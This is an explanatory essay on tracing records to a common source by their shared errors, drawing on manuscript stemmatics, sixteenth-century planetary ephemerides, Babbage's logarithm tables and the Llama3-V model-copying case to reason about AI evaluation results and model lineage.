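# Tracing AI Evaluation Results to a Common Source by Their Shared Errors

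## Why shared errors are evidence of a common source

Two records that contain the same mistakes may derive from a common source, such as a table, a list of answers or an earlier copy. Editors of ancient texts use this inference to work out which manuscripts descend from which. Testing organisations use it to look for copying between candidates, and in 1975 the historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich used it to sort sixteenth-century planetary predictions by the tables used to calculate them. AI evaluations also produce records that can share mistakes. Researchers ask a model questions, compare its answers with a list of correct ones and publish a score, and an error can enter or spread at each step.

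Shared errors are stronger evidence of a common source than shared correct results, because a result can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. Two almanacs that give the correct time for an eclipse may have calculated it independently, but two independent calculations are unlikely to both be eleven minutes late.

Overall agreement is therefore a poor guide to whether models share a common source, since two models may agree often only because both are good. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) show that two independent models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will agree on at least 81% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9). For two models that are right half the time, the minimum is 25%. Comparing which questions two models miss is not enough either. Goel and colleagues point out that an older measure of error overlap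 gives a perfect score to two models that are always wrong, even if they never give the same wrong answer. The comparison should use the full error pattern, meaning which questions a source gets wrong and in what way.

Errors also differ in how they arise. Some are random slips, as when a scribe skips a line or a clerk adds a column wrongly. Language models, the AI systems that produce text, usually choose their words partly at random. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) describes how they give a spread of answers when asked the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. Because random slips happen afresh each time, unrelated records seldom share them.

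A copied slip starts as a random slip in a record that somebody then reproduces. For example, a misprinted figure in a table reappears in every book whose author took the figure from that table. Such an error affects a single entry and is unrelated to the figures around it. It would have disappeared if the later author had redone the calculation.

Systematic errors come from a wrong parameter. An astronomer who starts from a slightly wrong value for a planet's orbit will get many positions wrong by related amounts, however careful the arithmetic. Anyone who copies that value will get the same pattern of errors, even for dates the first astronomer never worked out. An AI model's behaviour also depends on many numerical parameters, called weights, and a model built on another's weights can repeat its errors on questions that neither has been asked before. An investigator can therefore use new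 questions to look for a shared systematic error, but not for a copied slip. However, two people can arrive at the same wrong parameter separately, from the same bad observations or by the same plausible shortcut. Bradley found that wrong answers correlate across language models, so random slips cannot explain all of them, but the correlation alone does not show whether the models inherited the fault or came to it separately.

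### The common-error method

Textual critics turned this reasoning into a procedure. The original manuscripts of the Greek and Latin classics are lost, so editors work from copies of copies, which they try to arrange in a family tree. The method is often named after Karl Lachmann (1793–1851), a German classical scholar who reconstructed the supposed earliest manuscript of Lucretius. Paolo Chiesa explains in Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020) that the name is largely undeserved, because many scholars built the method between the late eighteenth century and the early twentieth. Another German, Paul Maas, stated it most consistently.

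A shared departure from the original is evidence that manuscripts are related, but a shared correct reading is not, because many scribes may each have copied it faithfully from different manuscripts. Maas (1927), in *Textkritik*, draws two rules from this. If one manuscript has all the errors of another surviving manuscript and at least one more of its own, it descends from that other. If two manuscripts share errors that no other manuscript has, and each also has an error of its own, both descend from a lost copy that was not the ancestor of the rest. The second rule requires each manuscript to have its own error because otherwise one might be the source of the other.

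Maas later named the two functions. He first defined "conjunctive" errors, which link copies, and "separative" errors, which keep them apart, in a one-page text of October 1935 that Ziffer (2021) published in *Stemmatologisches*. The University of Helsinki's *Error, separative* defines a separative error as a mistake in manuscript A that the scribe of manuscript B could not have corrected by guesswork. If B lacks the mistake, it does not derive from A.

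Chiesa gives a real example, Seneca's satire on the death of the emperor Claudius, which survives in three main manuscripts, now in St. Gallen, London and Valenciennes. The St. Gallen copy is the oldest, but the other two could hardly descend from it, because they correctly have "erat resonante" where it has the senseless "fratrae sonante". The London and Valenciennes copies both have a meaningless "actibus" where Seneca wrote "ac talibus" ("and such"). Neither can have been copied from the other, since the Valenciennes copy has errors that the London copy lacks, and the London copy is the most recent of the three. Chiesa therefore infers that both descend from a lost copy. They also share the error "nimium" ("too much") for the rare word "mimum" ("mime"), but Chiesa puts no weight on it. A medieval scribe could easily have replaced an unfamiliar word with a familiar one that resembled it,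 and two scribes could have done so separately.

Textual critics call this independent repetition polygenesis. It can happen by chance or because some errors are easier to make than others in certain circumstances, according to the University of Helsinki's *Polygenesis*. To be useful for tracing descent, an error has to be hard to make twice and hard to correct, since a later scribe will fix an obvious mistake, removing the evidence that the copies are related. Maas called such an error a *Leitfehler*, or guiding error. The University of Helsinki's *Leitfehler* explains that he had in mind the *Leitfossil*, the index fossil of palaeontology. Few errors meet the standard perfectly, and some scholars now treat it as a matter of degree and give different errors different weights. The University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant* describes several attempts to do this since 2000.

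Polygenesis is not the method's only weakness. Maas also assumes that every scribe copies from only one model. A scribe with two models can take some readings from each, and then no simple family tree fits. Among three copies, for example, each pair may share errors that the third lacks. A scribe can do worse damage by choosing the right reading from whichever model has it. Chiesa observes that the resulting copy may look like the best of all, because every error that would have revealed its parentage is gone. Maas found a partial safeguard in obvious corruptions, especially gaps. These pass from a copy to its direct descendants but hardly ever to copies on other branches, presumably because scribes don't take obvious errors from a second model. They often reveal the main line of descent even where the other relationships are unclear.

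Textual critics call derivation from more than one source "contamination". In AI research, that word usually means the leaking of test questions into a model's training data, so "mixed descent" is the safer name.

### How AI results come to share a source

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, on which researchers compare models. Its answer key lists the answers that count as correct. People compile the key, and some of its answers may be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option items from Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a widely used benchmark. Test software gives the items to the model, reads the replies and computes the score.

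Developers train a language model in stages. In the first and largest, a program adjusts the model's weights so that the model gets better at predicting a huge body of text, the training data. A saved version of the weights is called a checkpoint. Fine-tuning trains an existing checkpoint further, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of data, so the new model starts with everything in the old weights, including their faults. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can differ from its teacher in size and design and share none of its weights, but it can still learn the teacher's wrong answers because they were among the outputs it was trained on.

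Two published results can have a common source even if the models are unrelated. The simplest case is a copied score, where someone compiling a table takes a figure from another table instead of running the test, and copies any misprint with it. Two teams that run the test themselves may still use the same answer key, and where the key is wrong, both will mark a correct answer as a failure. Shared test software can have a similar effect, for example by misreading replies in a format its programmers did not expect. In all these cases the error is in the marking or the reporting, and checking the models' original replies would reveal it.

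Shared errors can also come from how the models were trained. Two developers may train on the same web pages and so teach their models the same falsehood. If those pages include a benchmark's items or answers, which is called test-set contamination, a model may also learn the mistakes in the answer key. One model may have been trained on the other's outputs, or both on the outputs of a third. Or one may have started from the other's checkpoint and inherited its weights. These causes leave much of the same evidence, because in each case two models give the same wrong answer to the same item.

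Sources of shared errors can also combine. For example, a developer can fine-tune one company's checkpoint on the outputs of another company's model when both companies had already trained on much of the same web text. The resulting model has a more complicated lineage than a medieval manuscript copied from two earlier ones.

### Weighing a set of shared errors

Some errors are stronger evidence of a common source than others, and the likelihood ratio measures this strength. It is the probability of the evidence if there is a common source, divided by its probability if there is none. A ratio of 1 means the evidence does not help decide between the two, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against a common source.

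The ratio also explains why a shared wrong answer is stronger evidence of copying than a shared right one. Suppose that nine in ten unrelated models answer a four-option question correctly, and the rest divide evenly among the three wrong options. If model B copies model A perfectly, their answers always match. When A is right, an unrelated model matches it with probability 0.9, so a match favours copying by a factor of only 1.1. When A is wrong, an unrelated model picks the same wrong option with probability one in thirty, so a match favours copying by a factor of 30.

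Examiners worked on this problem long before AI researchers did. Holland (1996), in *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees*, set out the theory of the K-index, which Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, uses to assess whether two candidates agree too often in their wrong answers. Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, count all identical answers, right and wrong. The probability that two honest students will match varies by question, and copying an answer raises it to 1. They proved that the likelihood ratio rises with the number of matches, whichever questions the student copied, so flagging the pairs with the most matches, relative to what honest work would produce, is the most powerful test at a given rate of false alarms.

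The proof assumes the match probabilities are known. In practice somebody has to estimate them, and Romero and colleagues warn that a wrong estimate can lead to wrong conclusions. They also mention that two people with very similar schooling are likely to give similar answers, which is a rival explanation for the matches.

An invented example shows how much depends on the estimate. Two models both miss the same 30 four-option items, and on 24 of the 30 they choose the same wrong option. Suppose that a common source would make them match 90% of the time. Let *n* be the number of items both miss, *m* the number of matches, *p* the probability of a match given a common source, and *q* the chance rate, meaning the probability of a match between models with no such source. Then

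likelihood ratio = (*p*/*q*)^*m* × ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))^(*n* − *m*)

Each item has three wrong options. If unrelated models chose among them evenly, they would match one time in three, so each match multiplies the ratio by 0.9 ÷ 0.333, or 2.7, and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.1 ÷ 0.667, or 0.15. Twenty-four matches and six mismatches together multiply the ratio by about 257,000.

But wrong options are seldom equally attractive. If each item has one tempting wrong option that makes unrelated models match 60% of the time, a match multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and a mismatch multiplies it by 0.25, so the same answers now give a ratio of about 4. At a chance rate of two in three, the ratio is almost exactly 1. At 80%, it is about a quarter, and the same 24 matches are evidence against a common source. A 60% rate is not an extreme assumption, since Kim and colleagues measured the same average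 over all pairs of their 71 models, including related pairs. The assumed 90% match rate for models with a common source matters much less. If it were 80%, the ratio would be about 970,000 with equally attractive wrong options and about 16 with the 60% chance rate.

The formula multiplies the items together as if they were independent, meaning that once we know whether the models have a common source, a match on one item does not make a match on the next more likely. Benchmarks often break this assumption because they contain several questions on the same fact or several versions of one problem. Suppose the 30 items were ten questions in three wordings each, and the models matched on all three wordings of eight questions and on no wording of the other two. There would then be only ten pieces of evidence, and the ratio of 257,000 would shrink to its cube root, about 64.

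The odds that two models have a common source depend on the prior odds as well as the likelihood ratio. If one pair of models in a thousand had a common source of the suspected kind, a likelihood ratio of 257,000 would give odds of about 257 to 1 in favour of such a source, while a ratio of 4 would give odds of about 250 to 1 against it.

Shared errors in AI results raise three questions. The first is what the later result inherited, because a copied number, a faulty answer key and a set of weights each require different evidence. The second is how often the errors would match by chance, which depends on what is alleged. If the allegation is distillation, the right comparison is with models that had similar training data but no common teacher, because models trained on the same web pages will already share some mistakes. The third is which routes of descent are still possible. The same 24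 matches could arise if the first model learned from the second, the second from the first, or both from a third that nobody has examined. Release dates can rule out some of these routes, as can errors that only one of the two models makes, provided that later training could not have removed them from the other.

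## Planetary and logarithm tables

Historians of science have asked the same questions about old numerical tables. These are good test cases because many of the suspected sources survive and historians can now calculate the correct values. Gingerich studied planetary tables that almanac-makers had calculated from inherited numbers. In the 1820s, the English mathematician Charles Babbage examined logarithm tables in which publishers had reproduced individual wrong figures for nearly two hundred years.

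### Error curves for the planets

Sixteenth-century astronomers made predictions in three steps, as an essay in the journal Inference explains. They started with a geometrical theory, either the one Ptolemy set out in the second century or the one Copernicus published in 1543. General tables calculated from the theory could be used for any date. An almanac-maker then used the tables to calculate an ephemeris, a list of predicted positions for particular days. A team of astronomers in thirteenth-century Toledo produced the Alfonsine Tables, which followed Ptolemy. In 1551 the German astronomer Erasmus Reinhold published the Prutenic Tables, which were based on Copernicus's theory.

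Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, measured the errors in several printed ephemerides. For each date, he took a planet's printed longitude (its position along the Sun's yearly path through the stars) and subtracted the longitude that Bryant Tuckerman had computed by modern methods and published in 1964. A colleague, Barbara Welther, plotted the differences over time. Gingerich was mainly disputing the claim by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, that astronomy had been in crisis before Copernicus. Griffiths's reply, *Was There a Crisis Before the Copernican Revolution?* (1988), concerns the same claim.

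The curves fell into two families, and Gingerich called their patterns "as distinctive as fingerprints". Johannes Stoeffler, the leading ephemeris-maker of the early sixteenth century, and Cyprian Leovitius, who worked a generation later, both used the Alfonsine Tables and made similar errors. Johannes Stadius, Michael Maestlin and Giovanni Antonio Magini used Copernicus's parameters, and their errors resembled one another but not those of Stoeffler and Leovitius.

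The size of the errors alone would not have distinguished the families. Both sometimes misplaced Mars by about 5 degrees of longitude, ten times the apparent width of the full Moon. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe compared both kinds of prediction with his own observations, and the Inference essay tabulates his results. On 2 April 1583, the Alfonsine prediction put the Sun 19 arc minutes (sixtieths of a degree) ahead of where Tycho observed it, and the Copernican prediction put it 19 arc minutes behind, so the two errors differed only in direction. On 10 August 1593, the Alfonsine prediction for Mars was 5.3 degrees ahead and the Copernican one was 4.1 degrees behind.

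Members of a family share the pattern in which their errors rise and fall. If an astronomer has a slightly wrong value for the shape of Mars's orbit, the effect on the predicted longitude depends on where Mars and the Earth are, and is greatest when they are close together. When the two planets return to nearly the same places, the error returns too, and Gingerich pointed to close agreement in the Mars curves after 15 and 32 years. The Earth overtakes Mars about every 780 days, and seven of these intervals come to just under 15 years and fifteen to just over 32. Johannes Kepler complained that Copernican predictions for Mars were nearly 5 degrees out in 1625, and Tycho had found errors of about that size in August 1593, 32 years earlier.

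Stoeffler's predictions end in 1551 and Leovitius's begin in 1556, so Leovitius cannot have copied any positions from Stoeffler. The recurrence must therefore come from a means of calculation that the two men shared.

A printed longitude has three parts:

printed longitude = true longitude + error from the tables + slips

If two ephemerides for the same date were calculated from the same tables, subtracting one longitude from the other removes both the true longitude and the tables' error, leaving only the slips. Comparing them is therefore enough to show that they agree, without modern astronomy. Gingerich needed Tuckerman's positions to show that such ephemerides shared errors, and to compare predictions for different years.

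The slips appear on the curves as jagged departures from a smooth line. Stadius made many, and his errors for Jupiter vary erratically around May 1583, when Jupiter and Saturn were in conjunction. Gingerich attributed this to "computational noise". Tycho, who used Stadius's ephemeris for a time, thought him "more facile than accurate". Tycho's notebooks have slips too. On 24 August 1593 the recorded Alfonsine error for Mars is about 3 arc minutes, although it was 5 degrees the day before and 4.7 degrees five days later. The Inference essay treats this as a probable mistake in recording the prediction. The Copernican error for the same day, 5.6 degrees, is also a degree larger than the neighbouring entries and the only one that month above 5 degrees. Gingerich's statement that the Copernican errors of August 1593 exceeded 5 degrees may therefore rest on one doubtful entry, though an error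 of 4.5 degrees would support his argument nearly as well.

### Recalculating from the suspected source

Gingerich also tested this more directly by recomputing the Alfonsine Tables, and found that they followed Ptolemy's theory without additions. For each of the outer planets, the theory uses an off-centre circle, a point from which the motion along that circle looks uniform, and one smaller circle, the epicycle, that carries the planet. Almost all the parameters were Ptolemy's. The main change was an oscillation that the Alfonsine astronomers had added to precession, the slow drift of the equinoxes against the stars.

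He then used the tables to generate a position for every day over three centuries, and compared the results with those Stoeffler had printed. The agreement was so close that he felt "forced to conclude" that Stoeffler had used the Alfonsine Tables and nothing more elaborate.

The recalculation is stronger evidence than a resemblance between curves, which can place Stoeffler in a family but can't identify the family's source. It starts from a named candidate source and works out the figures, errors included, that Stoeffler would have printed if he had used it, so a mismatch could have ruled that source out. The test also ruled out the rival explanation that Stoeffler had improved Ptolemy's system by adding epicycles to epicycles, as many historians believed astronomers were doing by 1500. His positions would then have differed from the recalculated ones. Gingerich later found a manuscript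 of the tables in Karlsruhe that he believed to be Stoeffler's personal copy, a kind of evidence that comparing errors cannot provide.

The test has limits. Gingerich's paper gives no figure for how close the agreement was. The Alfonsine parameters were also nearly all Ptolemy's, so an astronomer who worked directly from Ptolemy's book should have made planetary errors of much the same shape. The evidence for the Alfonsine Tables in particular is the treatment of precession, which affects all the planets together.

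### What a shared curve leaves open

A smooth error curve is good evidence of the parameters behind an ephemeris, but poor evidence of how its author got them. Maestlin stated on his title page that he had calculated from the Prutenic Tables. If he had instead copied his positions from Stadius, who had used the same tables, the smooth part of his curve would look the same. He could also have calculated from the *Tabulae Bergenses*, general tables that Stadius published under his own name in 1560 and that Gingerich describes as essentially a plagiarism of the Prutenic Tables. Anyone who used those would have reproduced the same errors.

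To decide between these routes, an investigator has to look at the errors. Maestlin's ephemeris covers 1577 to 1590, and Stadius's covers those years too. If the jagged errors in Stadius's positions for Jupiter also appeared in Maestlin's, that would be strong evidence of copying, since two people calculating separately from the same tables would be unlikely to make errors of the same size on the same days. If they did not appear, copying would be less likely but still possible, because a competent astronomer could have smoothed them out. Maestlin also apparently shared Tycho's low opinion of Stadius, which counts against copying.

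Preparing data for a comparison can destroy this evidence. Before the Mars curves were drawn, Gingerich corrected some of Stadius's misprints and more obvious miscalculations. Those corrections make sense for studying the effect of the parameters, but the misprints are the most useful part of the data for finding out whether one almanac-maker copied another.

Regiomontanus published an ephemeris for 1475 to 1506. The one by Stoeffler and his collaborator Jacob Pflaum starts in 1499, so the two overlap by about eight years. Gingerich had not yet established whether Stoeffler and Pflaum calculated those years afresh or reprinted Regiomontanus's figures. Both ephemerides are Alfonsine, so the smooth curves would look the same either way.

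The last edition of Stadius is a case of mixed descent. His predictions first ran from 1554 to 1570, later editions extended them to 1600, and the last, published after his death, continued to 1606. Gingerich thought the publisher had probably taken the additional years from Leovitius, whose own ephemeris stops in 1606. If so, a book under a Copernican astronomer's name ends with six years of Alfonsine predictions. An average over the whole volume would mostly hide this, but a year-by-year plot of the errors should change from one family's pattern to the other's at the beginning of 1601. This case is easy because the source changes at a single date. The sources would be much harder to separate if the publisher had taken Mars from one and Jupiter from the other, or had chosen between them day by day.

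### Johannes Angelus and a lost set of tables

A departure from the expected pattern can also point to a source. Johannes Angelus was a physician and astrologer who spent his last years in Vienna and died there in 1512. His earlier work relied on Regiomontanus, and his Latin calendar for 1489 repeats Regiomontanus's times for the new and full moons exactly. But in his almanacs for 1510 and 1512, the planetary positions depart from the Alfonsine Tables, although the positions for the Sun and Moon follow them.

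The differences are too large to be slips. Printed and manuscript ephemerides of the fifteenth century generally match a modern recalculation from the Alfonsine Tables to within about ten arc minutes. Over the two years of his almanacs, Angelus's longitudes for Mars were off by up to nearly 7 degrees, and Stoeffler and Pflaum's by no more than about 4. The two predictions must therefore have been some 3 degrees apart at times. Angelus's largest errors for Jupiter and Saturn were also about twice theirs, so the predictions he had announced as an improvement on the Alfonsine ones were worse.

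Angelus also did not simply adjust the older figures. Stoeffler and Pflaum often calculated the position of Mars only for every tenth day and filled in the days between with equal steps, so the planet's daily motion in their tables stays constant for ten days and then changes. In Angelus's almanacs the daily motion changes smoothly, as it would if he had calculated each day separately.

Angelus wrote that he had used new planetary tables by Georg Peurbach, a Viennese astronomer who had taught Regiomontanus and died in 1461. Ferrari D'Occhieppo's *Angelus (Engel), Johannes* also reports that Angelus spent his Vienna years improving Peurbach's tables. In 1514 another Viennese astronomer, Georg Tannstetter, listed new and unfinished tables of this kind among Peurbach's works, but nobody has found them. Historians have still reproduced the almanacs by altering two columns of the Alfonsine planetary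 tables and keeping the rest, so this is another case of mixed descent, this time within the calculation. Historians cannot separate Peurbach's changes from Angelus's without the lost tables or a second almanac calculated from them.

### Six wrong logarithms

The errors in logarithm tables had a different history. The logarithm of a number is the power to which ten must be raised to produce it, and a table of logarithms allowed people to multiply large numbers by adding small ones. In 1624, Henry Briggs published the logarithms of the numbers up to 20,000 and from 90,000 to 100,000. In 1628, Adriaan Vlacq published a table that filled the gap, giving every logarithm to ten decimal places. According to *Charles Babbage's Table of Logarithms (1827)* (Campbell-Kelly, 1987), all tables published for most of the next 300 years derived directly or indirectly from these two.

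While Babbage was preparing a new table for the Ordnance Survey of Ireland in the 1820s, a comparison of existing tables revealed six errors shared by several apparently independent works. *Vlacq's tables in Chinese* (Roegel, 2012) gives the wrong and correct values, which are shown below, each also rounded to seven places.

| Number | Vlacq's logarithm | Correct logarithm | Vlacq's, to seven places | Correct, to seven places |
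|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24626 | 4.3913939751 | 4.3913938751 | 4.3913940 | 4.3913939 |
| 38962 | 4.5906413420 | 4.5906412420 | 4.5906413 | 4.5906412 |
| 57628 | 4.7606335875 | 4.7606335475 | 4.7606336 | 4.7606335 |
| 57629 | 4.7606410436 | 4.7606410836 | 4.7606410 | 4.7606411 |
| 63747 | 4.8044597412 | 4.8044597512 | 4.8044597 | 4.8044598 |
| 67951 | 4.8321958424 | 4.8321958524 | 4.8321958 | 4.8321959 |

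Each error is a single wrong digit that changes the seventh decimal place. Most tables for practical use stopped at seven places, which is probably why these six stood out among the many errors in Vlacq.

*The Calculating Engine*, an article by the science writer Dionysius Lardner in the *Edinburgh Review* of July 1834, gives the fullest account of which tables had the six errors. All six appeared in thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822, in two sets from Paris, and in one each from Gouda, Avignon, Berlin and Florence. Until Babbage published his own tables, only Georg Vega's and the more recent printings of François Callet's were free of them.

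The Royal Society in London also owned a table of logarithms in Chinese characters, with no indication that it had been copied from another work. Babbage looked up the six numbers and found the same six errors. In an 1827 notice, he concluded that the Chinese table was a copy of Vlacq's, and called this conclusion "irresistible".

Babbage was right, though the six errors were not the only evidence. Roegel points out that Vega had already identified the source of the Chinese table in print, so Babbage may have known the source before he checked. The table also has the same layout as Vlacq's, with three columns of fifty logarithms on each page. A second Chinese volume, of trigonometric logarithms, matches another of Vlacq's books in the same way. Roegel lists the final digits of 19 logarithms of sines. Vlacq has 12 of them wrong, and the Chinese volume repeats all 12 errors.

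It is very unlikely that somebody made the same six errors independently. Two of them are in the entries for neighbouring numbers, 57628 and 57629, where a 4 and an 8 have changed places. According to Lardner, the two pieces of type came loose during printing, stuck to the inking balls, and were put back in the wrong holes. If so, the six errors come from at most five accidents. Suppose that the makers of an independent table misprinted one entry in a thousand. The chance of errors in all five places would be one in a million billion, and the chance of also printing the same wrong digits would be lower still. At any plausible misprint rate, the probability would remain far below the chance rates for multiple-choice answers.

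The same article also gives examples of people making identical errors of calculation. In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony organised a huge set of new tables for the French government, with nearly a hundred human "computers" doing the arithmetic. Two or more of them calculated each number separately, and on many occasions three or more got the same wrong result. In Britain, two people calculating a star catalogue for the Astronomical Society got wrong positions for the star χ Cephei that matched in every figure. The man who checked the catalogue did not notice. The astronomer Francis Baily suspected a mistake and recalculated the position, but at first he got the same wrong answer.

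Lardner does not say how often such coincidences occurred, so they cannot be used to estimate the rate expected by chance. They do show that it is unsafe to assume a rate near zero when people follow the same procedure and can all go wrong at the same step. It is also doubtful how independent Prony's workers were, because a small group of mathematicians had prepared the formulae and starting numbers for all of them. A mistake at that stage would have reached everyone who computed the entry, even if they never saw each other's results.

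An investigator therefore has to know whether a wrong figure is a misprint or a miscalculation. In 1874 the Scottish mathematician Edward Sang checked this using the differences between successive logarithms, which were printed in Vlacq's table. If a logarithm is wrong but the differences on either side of it are right, the person who calculated it must have had the correct value, and the mistake was made later.

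### Copied figures and inherited parameters

The six wrong logarithms are copied mistakes, so a publisher who corrected one would have left the other five in place. The errors that the ephemerides share are systematic. An astronomer who changed a parameter for Mars would have changed all the predictions for Mars.

The amount of evidence differs too. A curve for Mars may contain thousands of daily positions, but they are no more independent of one another than several wordings of the same question. The strength of the evidence depends on how many parameters the two tables share and how likely two astronomers would be to choose the same values independently. Six shared misprints can therefore be better evidence of copying than a thousand matching positions.

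Some errors have features of both copied slips and systematic errors. The *Opus Palatinum*, a large collection of trigonometric tables from 1596, began its columns of cotangents and cosecants with a serious mistake. The last nine figures of the first cotangent were wrong. Because of how its makers calculated the tables, the mistake carried over into the following entries, shrinking gradually until it disappeared on the eighty-sixth page. One fault produced a series of related errors, as a wrong parameter does, but anyone who later reprinted those pages copied the errors figure by figure.

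### Which table came first

Shared errors alone do not show who copied whom, but dates partly settle the question. The earliest work with the six errors is Vlacq's of 1628. The Chinese table is harder to date, but one surviving copy has a handwritten note by the Jesuit astronomer Ignatius Kögler, dated Beijing, 27 February 1721, and nothing suggests that the table is much older. Dates cannot show which table a later publisher copied, however, because several tables with these errors existed by 1721.

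The errors can narrow the choice. All six are in the logarithms of numbers between 20,000 and 90,000, which Briggs left out of his 1624 book, so that book cannot be their source. If Babbage had looked only at the logarithm of 80, he might have concluded that it could be, because Briggs has a misprint there that Vlacq copied and that Roegel also finds in the Chinese table. A shared error can be traced to where it first appeared, but the immediate source may be any later copy that kept it.

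The number of decimal places also helps identify a table's source. A publisher can shorten a ten-place logarithm to seven places but cannot recover the missing digits from a seven-place one. The Chinese table has ten places, so its makers cannot have worked from the seven-place tables used in London. A shortened table can still show the effect of an error in a digit it omits. Vlacq's mistakes at 57628 and 57629 are in the eighth decimal place, but Lardner counted sixteen seven-place tables in which the seventh figure is wrong, because the publishers had rounded Vlacq's faulty numbers.

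The Chinese table also has errors of its own. For example, the last number in its first volume is printed as 50,000 but should be 50,100. The table therefore meets Maas's rule for a descendant, which must have its source's errors and others besides. According to Roegel, Jesuit missionaries translated the tables or supervised the translation. Descent alone does not show that Chinese scholars passed off European work as their own, which the *Foreign Quarterly Review* accused them of doing in 1829.

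When a source exists in corrected and uncorrected versions, copied errors can show which version an editor used. After the fault in the *Opus Palatinum* was discovered, Bartholomaeus Pitiscus recalculated the eighty-six bad pages, and the new pages replaced the old ones in the few copies that had not yet been sold. A later editor named Schulze reproduced the whole faulty part when he reprinted the tables, because he used a copy in the Berlin Academy's library that still had the original pages.

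The same thing may be true of Vlacq. If the 4 and the 8 changed places partway through the printing, some copies of the 1628 edition should have the right figures. A table based on one of those copies would have four of the six errors. A missing error is therefore weak evidence of independence when copies of the source may have differed.

It is weaker still when a later editor has set out to remove mistakes. Vega's table of 1794 came with a long list of corrections to Vlacq and passed Babbage's test, but Sang showed in *On Last-Place Errors in Vlacq's Table of Logarithms* that it was still a copy. Sang had calculated the logarithms of the numbers from 200,000 to 300,000 to fifteen places. Every tenth one has the same decimals as an entry in Vlacq between 20,000 and 30,000, so he could check 10,000 entries. He found 42 errors. Two were misprints, and 40 were in the last decimal place, where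 Vlacq had carried too few extra digits to round safely. Babbage's error at 24626 falls in this range but is missing from Sang's list, so Sang seems to have left out mistakes that were already known.

Vega repeats all forty of the last-place errors and one of the two misprints. Six of the forty are especially damaging because they belong to numbers ending in zero. For example, the logarithm of 20280 has the same decimals as that of 2028, which Vlacq gives correctly, so anyone who compared the two entries would have seen the mistake. Sang concluded that Vega's printers had set their pages from Vlacq's table. Vega had never claimed to have recalculated it, and his corrections had removed the conspicuous signs of copying but left the small ones.

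Other authors were less candid. In 1658 the English mathematician John Newton (no relation of Isaac) published an eight-place table in which he wrote scornfully of "Vlaq the Dutchman" and his corrupt copy. He also described a method of calculating logarithms, which might lead readers to think he had used it. Sang compared the two tables and found that Newton had copied Vlacq's misprints.

Babbage's own table, published in 1827, was also a copy, but it doesn't contain the six errors. Campbell-Kelly explains that Babbage had the type set directly from Callet's table, with corrections, because working from a printed book avoided transcription mistakes. His readers then checked the proofs against Callet, Vega, Hutton, Briggs, Gardiner and Taylor. They found 32 errors in the last sheets before the printers cast the plates, and eight more afterwards. Babbage saw no contradiction between copying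 Callet and complaining about the Chinese table, because he objected only to copying without acknowledgement or checking. Comparing errors can detect a lack of checking far more easily than a lack of acknowledgement.

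## Llama3-V and the unpublished bamboo-slip data

In 2024 the Chinese company ModelBest concluded that three young programmers had released a copy of its AI model under the name Llama3-V. Its test for copying was less public than Babbage's check of the Chinese logarithms, which used errors that anyone could find in a printed book. ModelBest's model had learned to read ancient bamboo slips from images that the company said it had never published.

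### From release to apology

On 29 May 2024, Siddharth Sharma, Aksh Garg and Mustafa Aljadery announced Llama3-V, a multimodal model, which takes images as well as text. Sharma and Garg were computer science students at Stanford University, and Aljadery had studied at the University of Southern California. They said the model cost less than $500 to train and performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4V. Llama3-V soon reached the front page of the trending list on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to Koolearn (2024).

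Other programmers noticed that Llama3-V closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which ModelBest and a laboratory at Tsinghua University had released earlier in May. On MiniCPM's Hugging Face page, a user called pzc163 accused the Llama3-V project of "stealing a lot of academic work". Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model* describes a longer GitHub thread in which the same user listed copied code and wrong answers that both models gave. Aljadery replied that Llama3-V was older than MiniCPM's public release and had reused only one component, which came from another project.

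On 2 June, ModelBest announced that Llama3-V could read the bamboo slips and made the same mistakes as MiniCPM, the technology news site TechNode reported. Two of Llama3-V's developers conceded the same day that "our architecture is very similar" to MiniCPM's, according to Peng's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*. Sharma and Garg apologised and withdrew the model on 3 June (4 June in China).

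The apology does not explain how Llama3-V was made. Sharma and Garg said that Aljadery had written the code and that their role was to promote the model. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* quotes Sharma as saying that they had asked Aljadery for the training code and received no reply. They admitted failing to check that the work was original. The case that Llama3-V was a copy therefore depends on the technical evidence.

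### A skill learned from private images

The slips, donated to Tsinghua in 2008, carry Chinese texts from the Warring States period (475–221 BC) in a script very different from modern Chinese. *Stanford students apologize for copying Chinese-developed open source AI model* (Zhu and Zhao, 2024) reports that Li Dahai, ModelBest's chief executive, said his team had spent several months scanning the texts character by character and labelling the images. Liu Zhiyuan, the company's chief scientist and a professor at Tsinghua, called the resulting ability to read the slips an "easter egg", a programmers' term for a hidden feature.

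The images were private, but ModelBest had released the model's weights for anyone to download. The weights contained whatever the model had learned from the slips, so someone who copied them would also have copied the ability to read the slips, perhaps without knowing it was there.

Public training data is unlikely to explain these shared mistakes, though it often explains others. Both models were built on Llama 3, a language model that Meta had released openly, so they should have had some errors in common. But the version they used handled only text, so it could not have been the source of their ability to read pictures of slips. If ModelBest's account of its data is right, its labelled images were not public, so neither model could have learned this from a public copy of them.

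Shared correct answers were also strong evidence in this test, though they are usually weak evidence. Very few models could read a Warring States character, so a correct reading was a sign of special training. If an unrelated model had a 1% chance of reading a given character, and a copy of MiniCPM had a 90% chance of repeating MiniCPM's correct reading, a match would be 90 times as likely from a copy. Hundreds of matches would not each contribute another factor of 90, because a model trained on the script for any reason would read many characters correctly.

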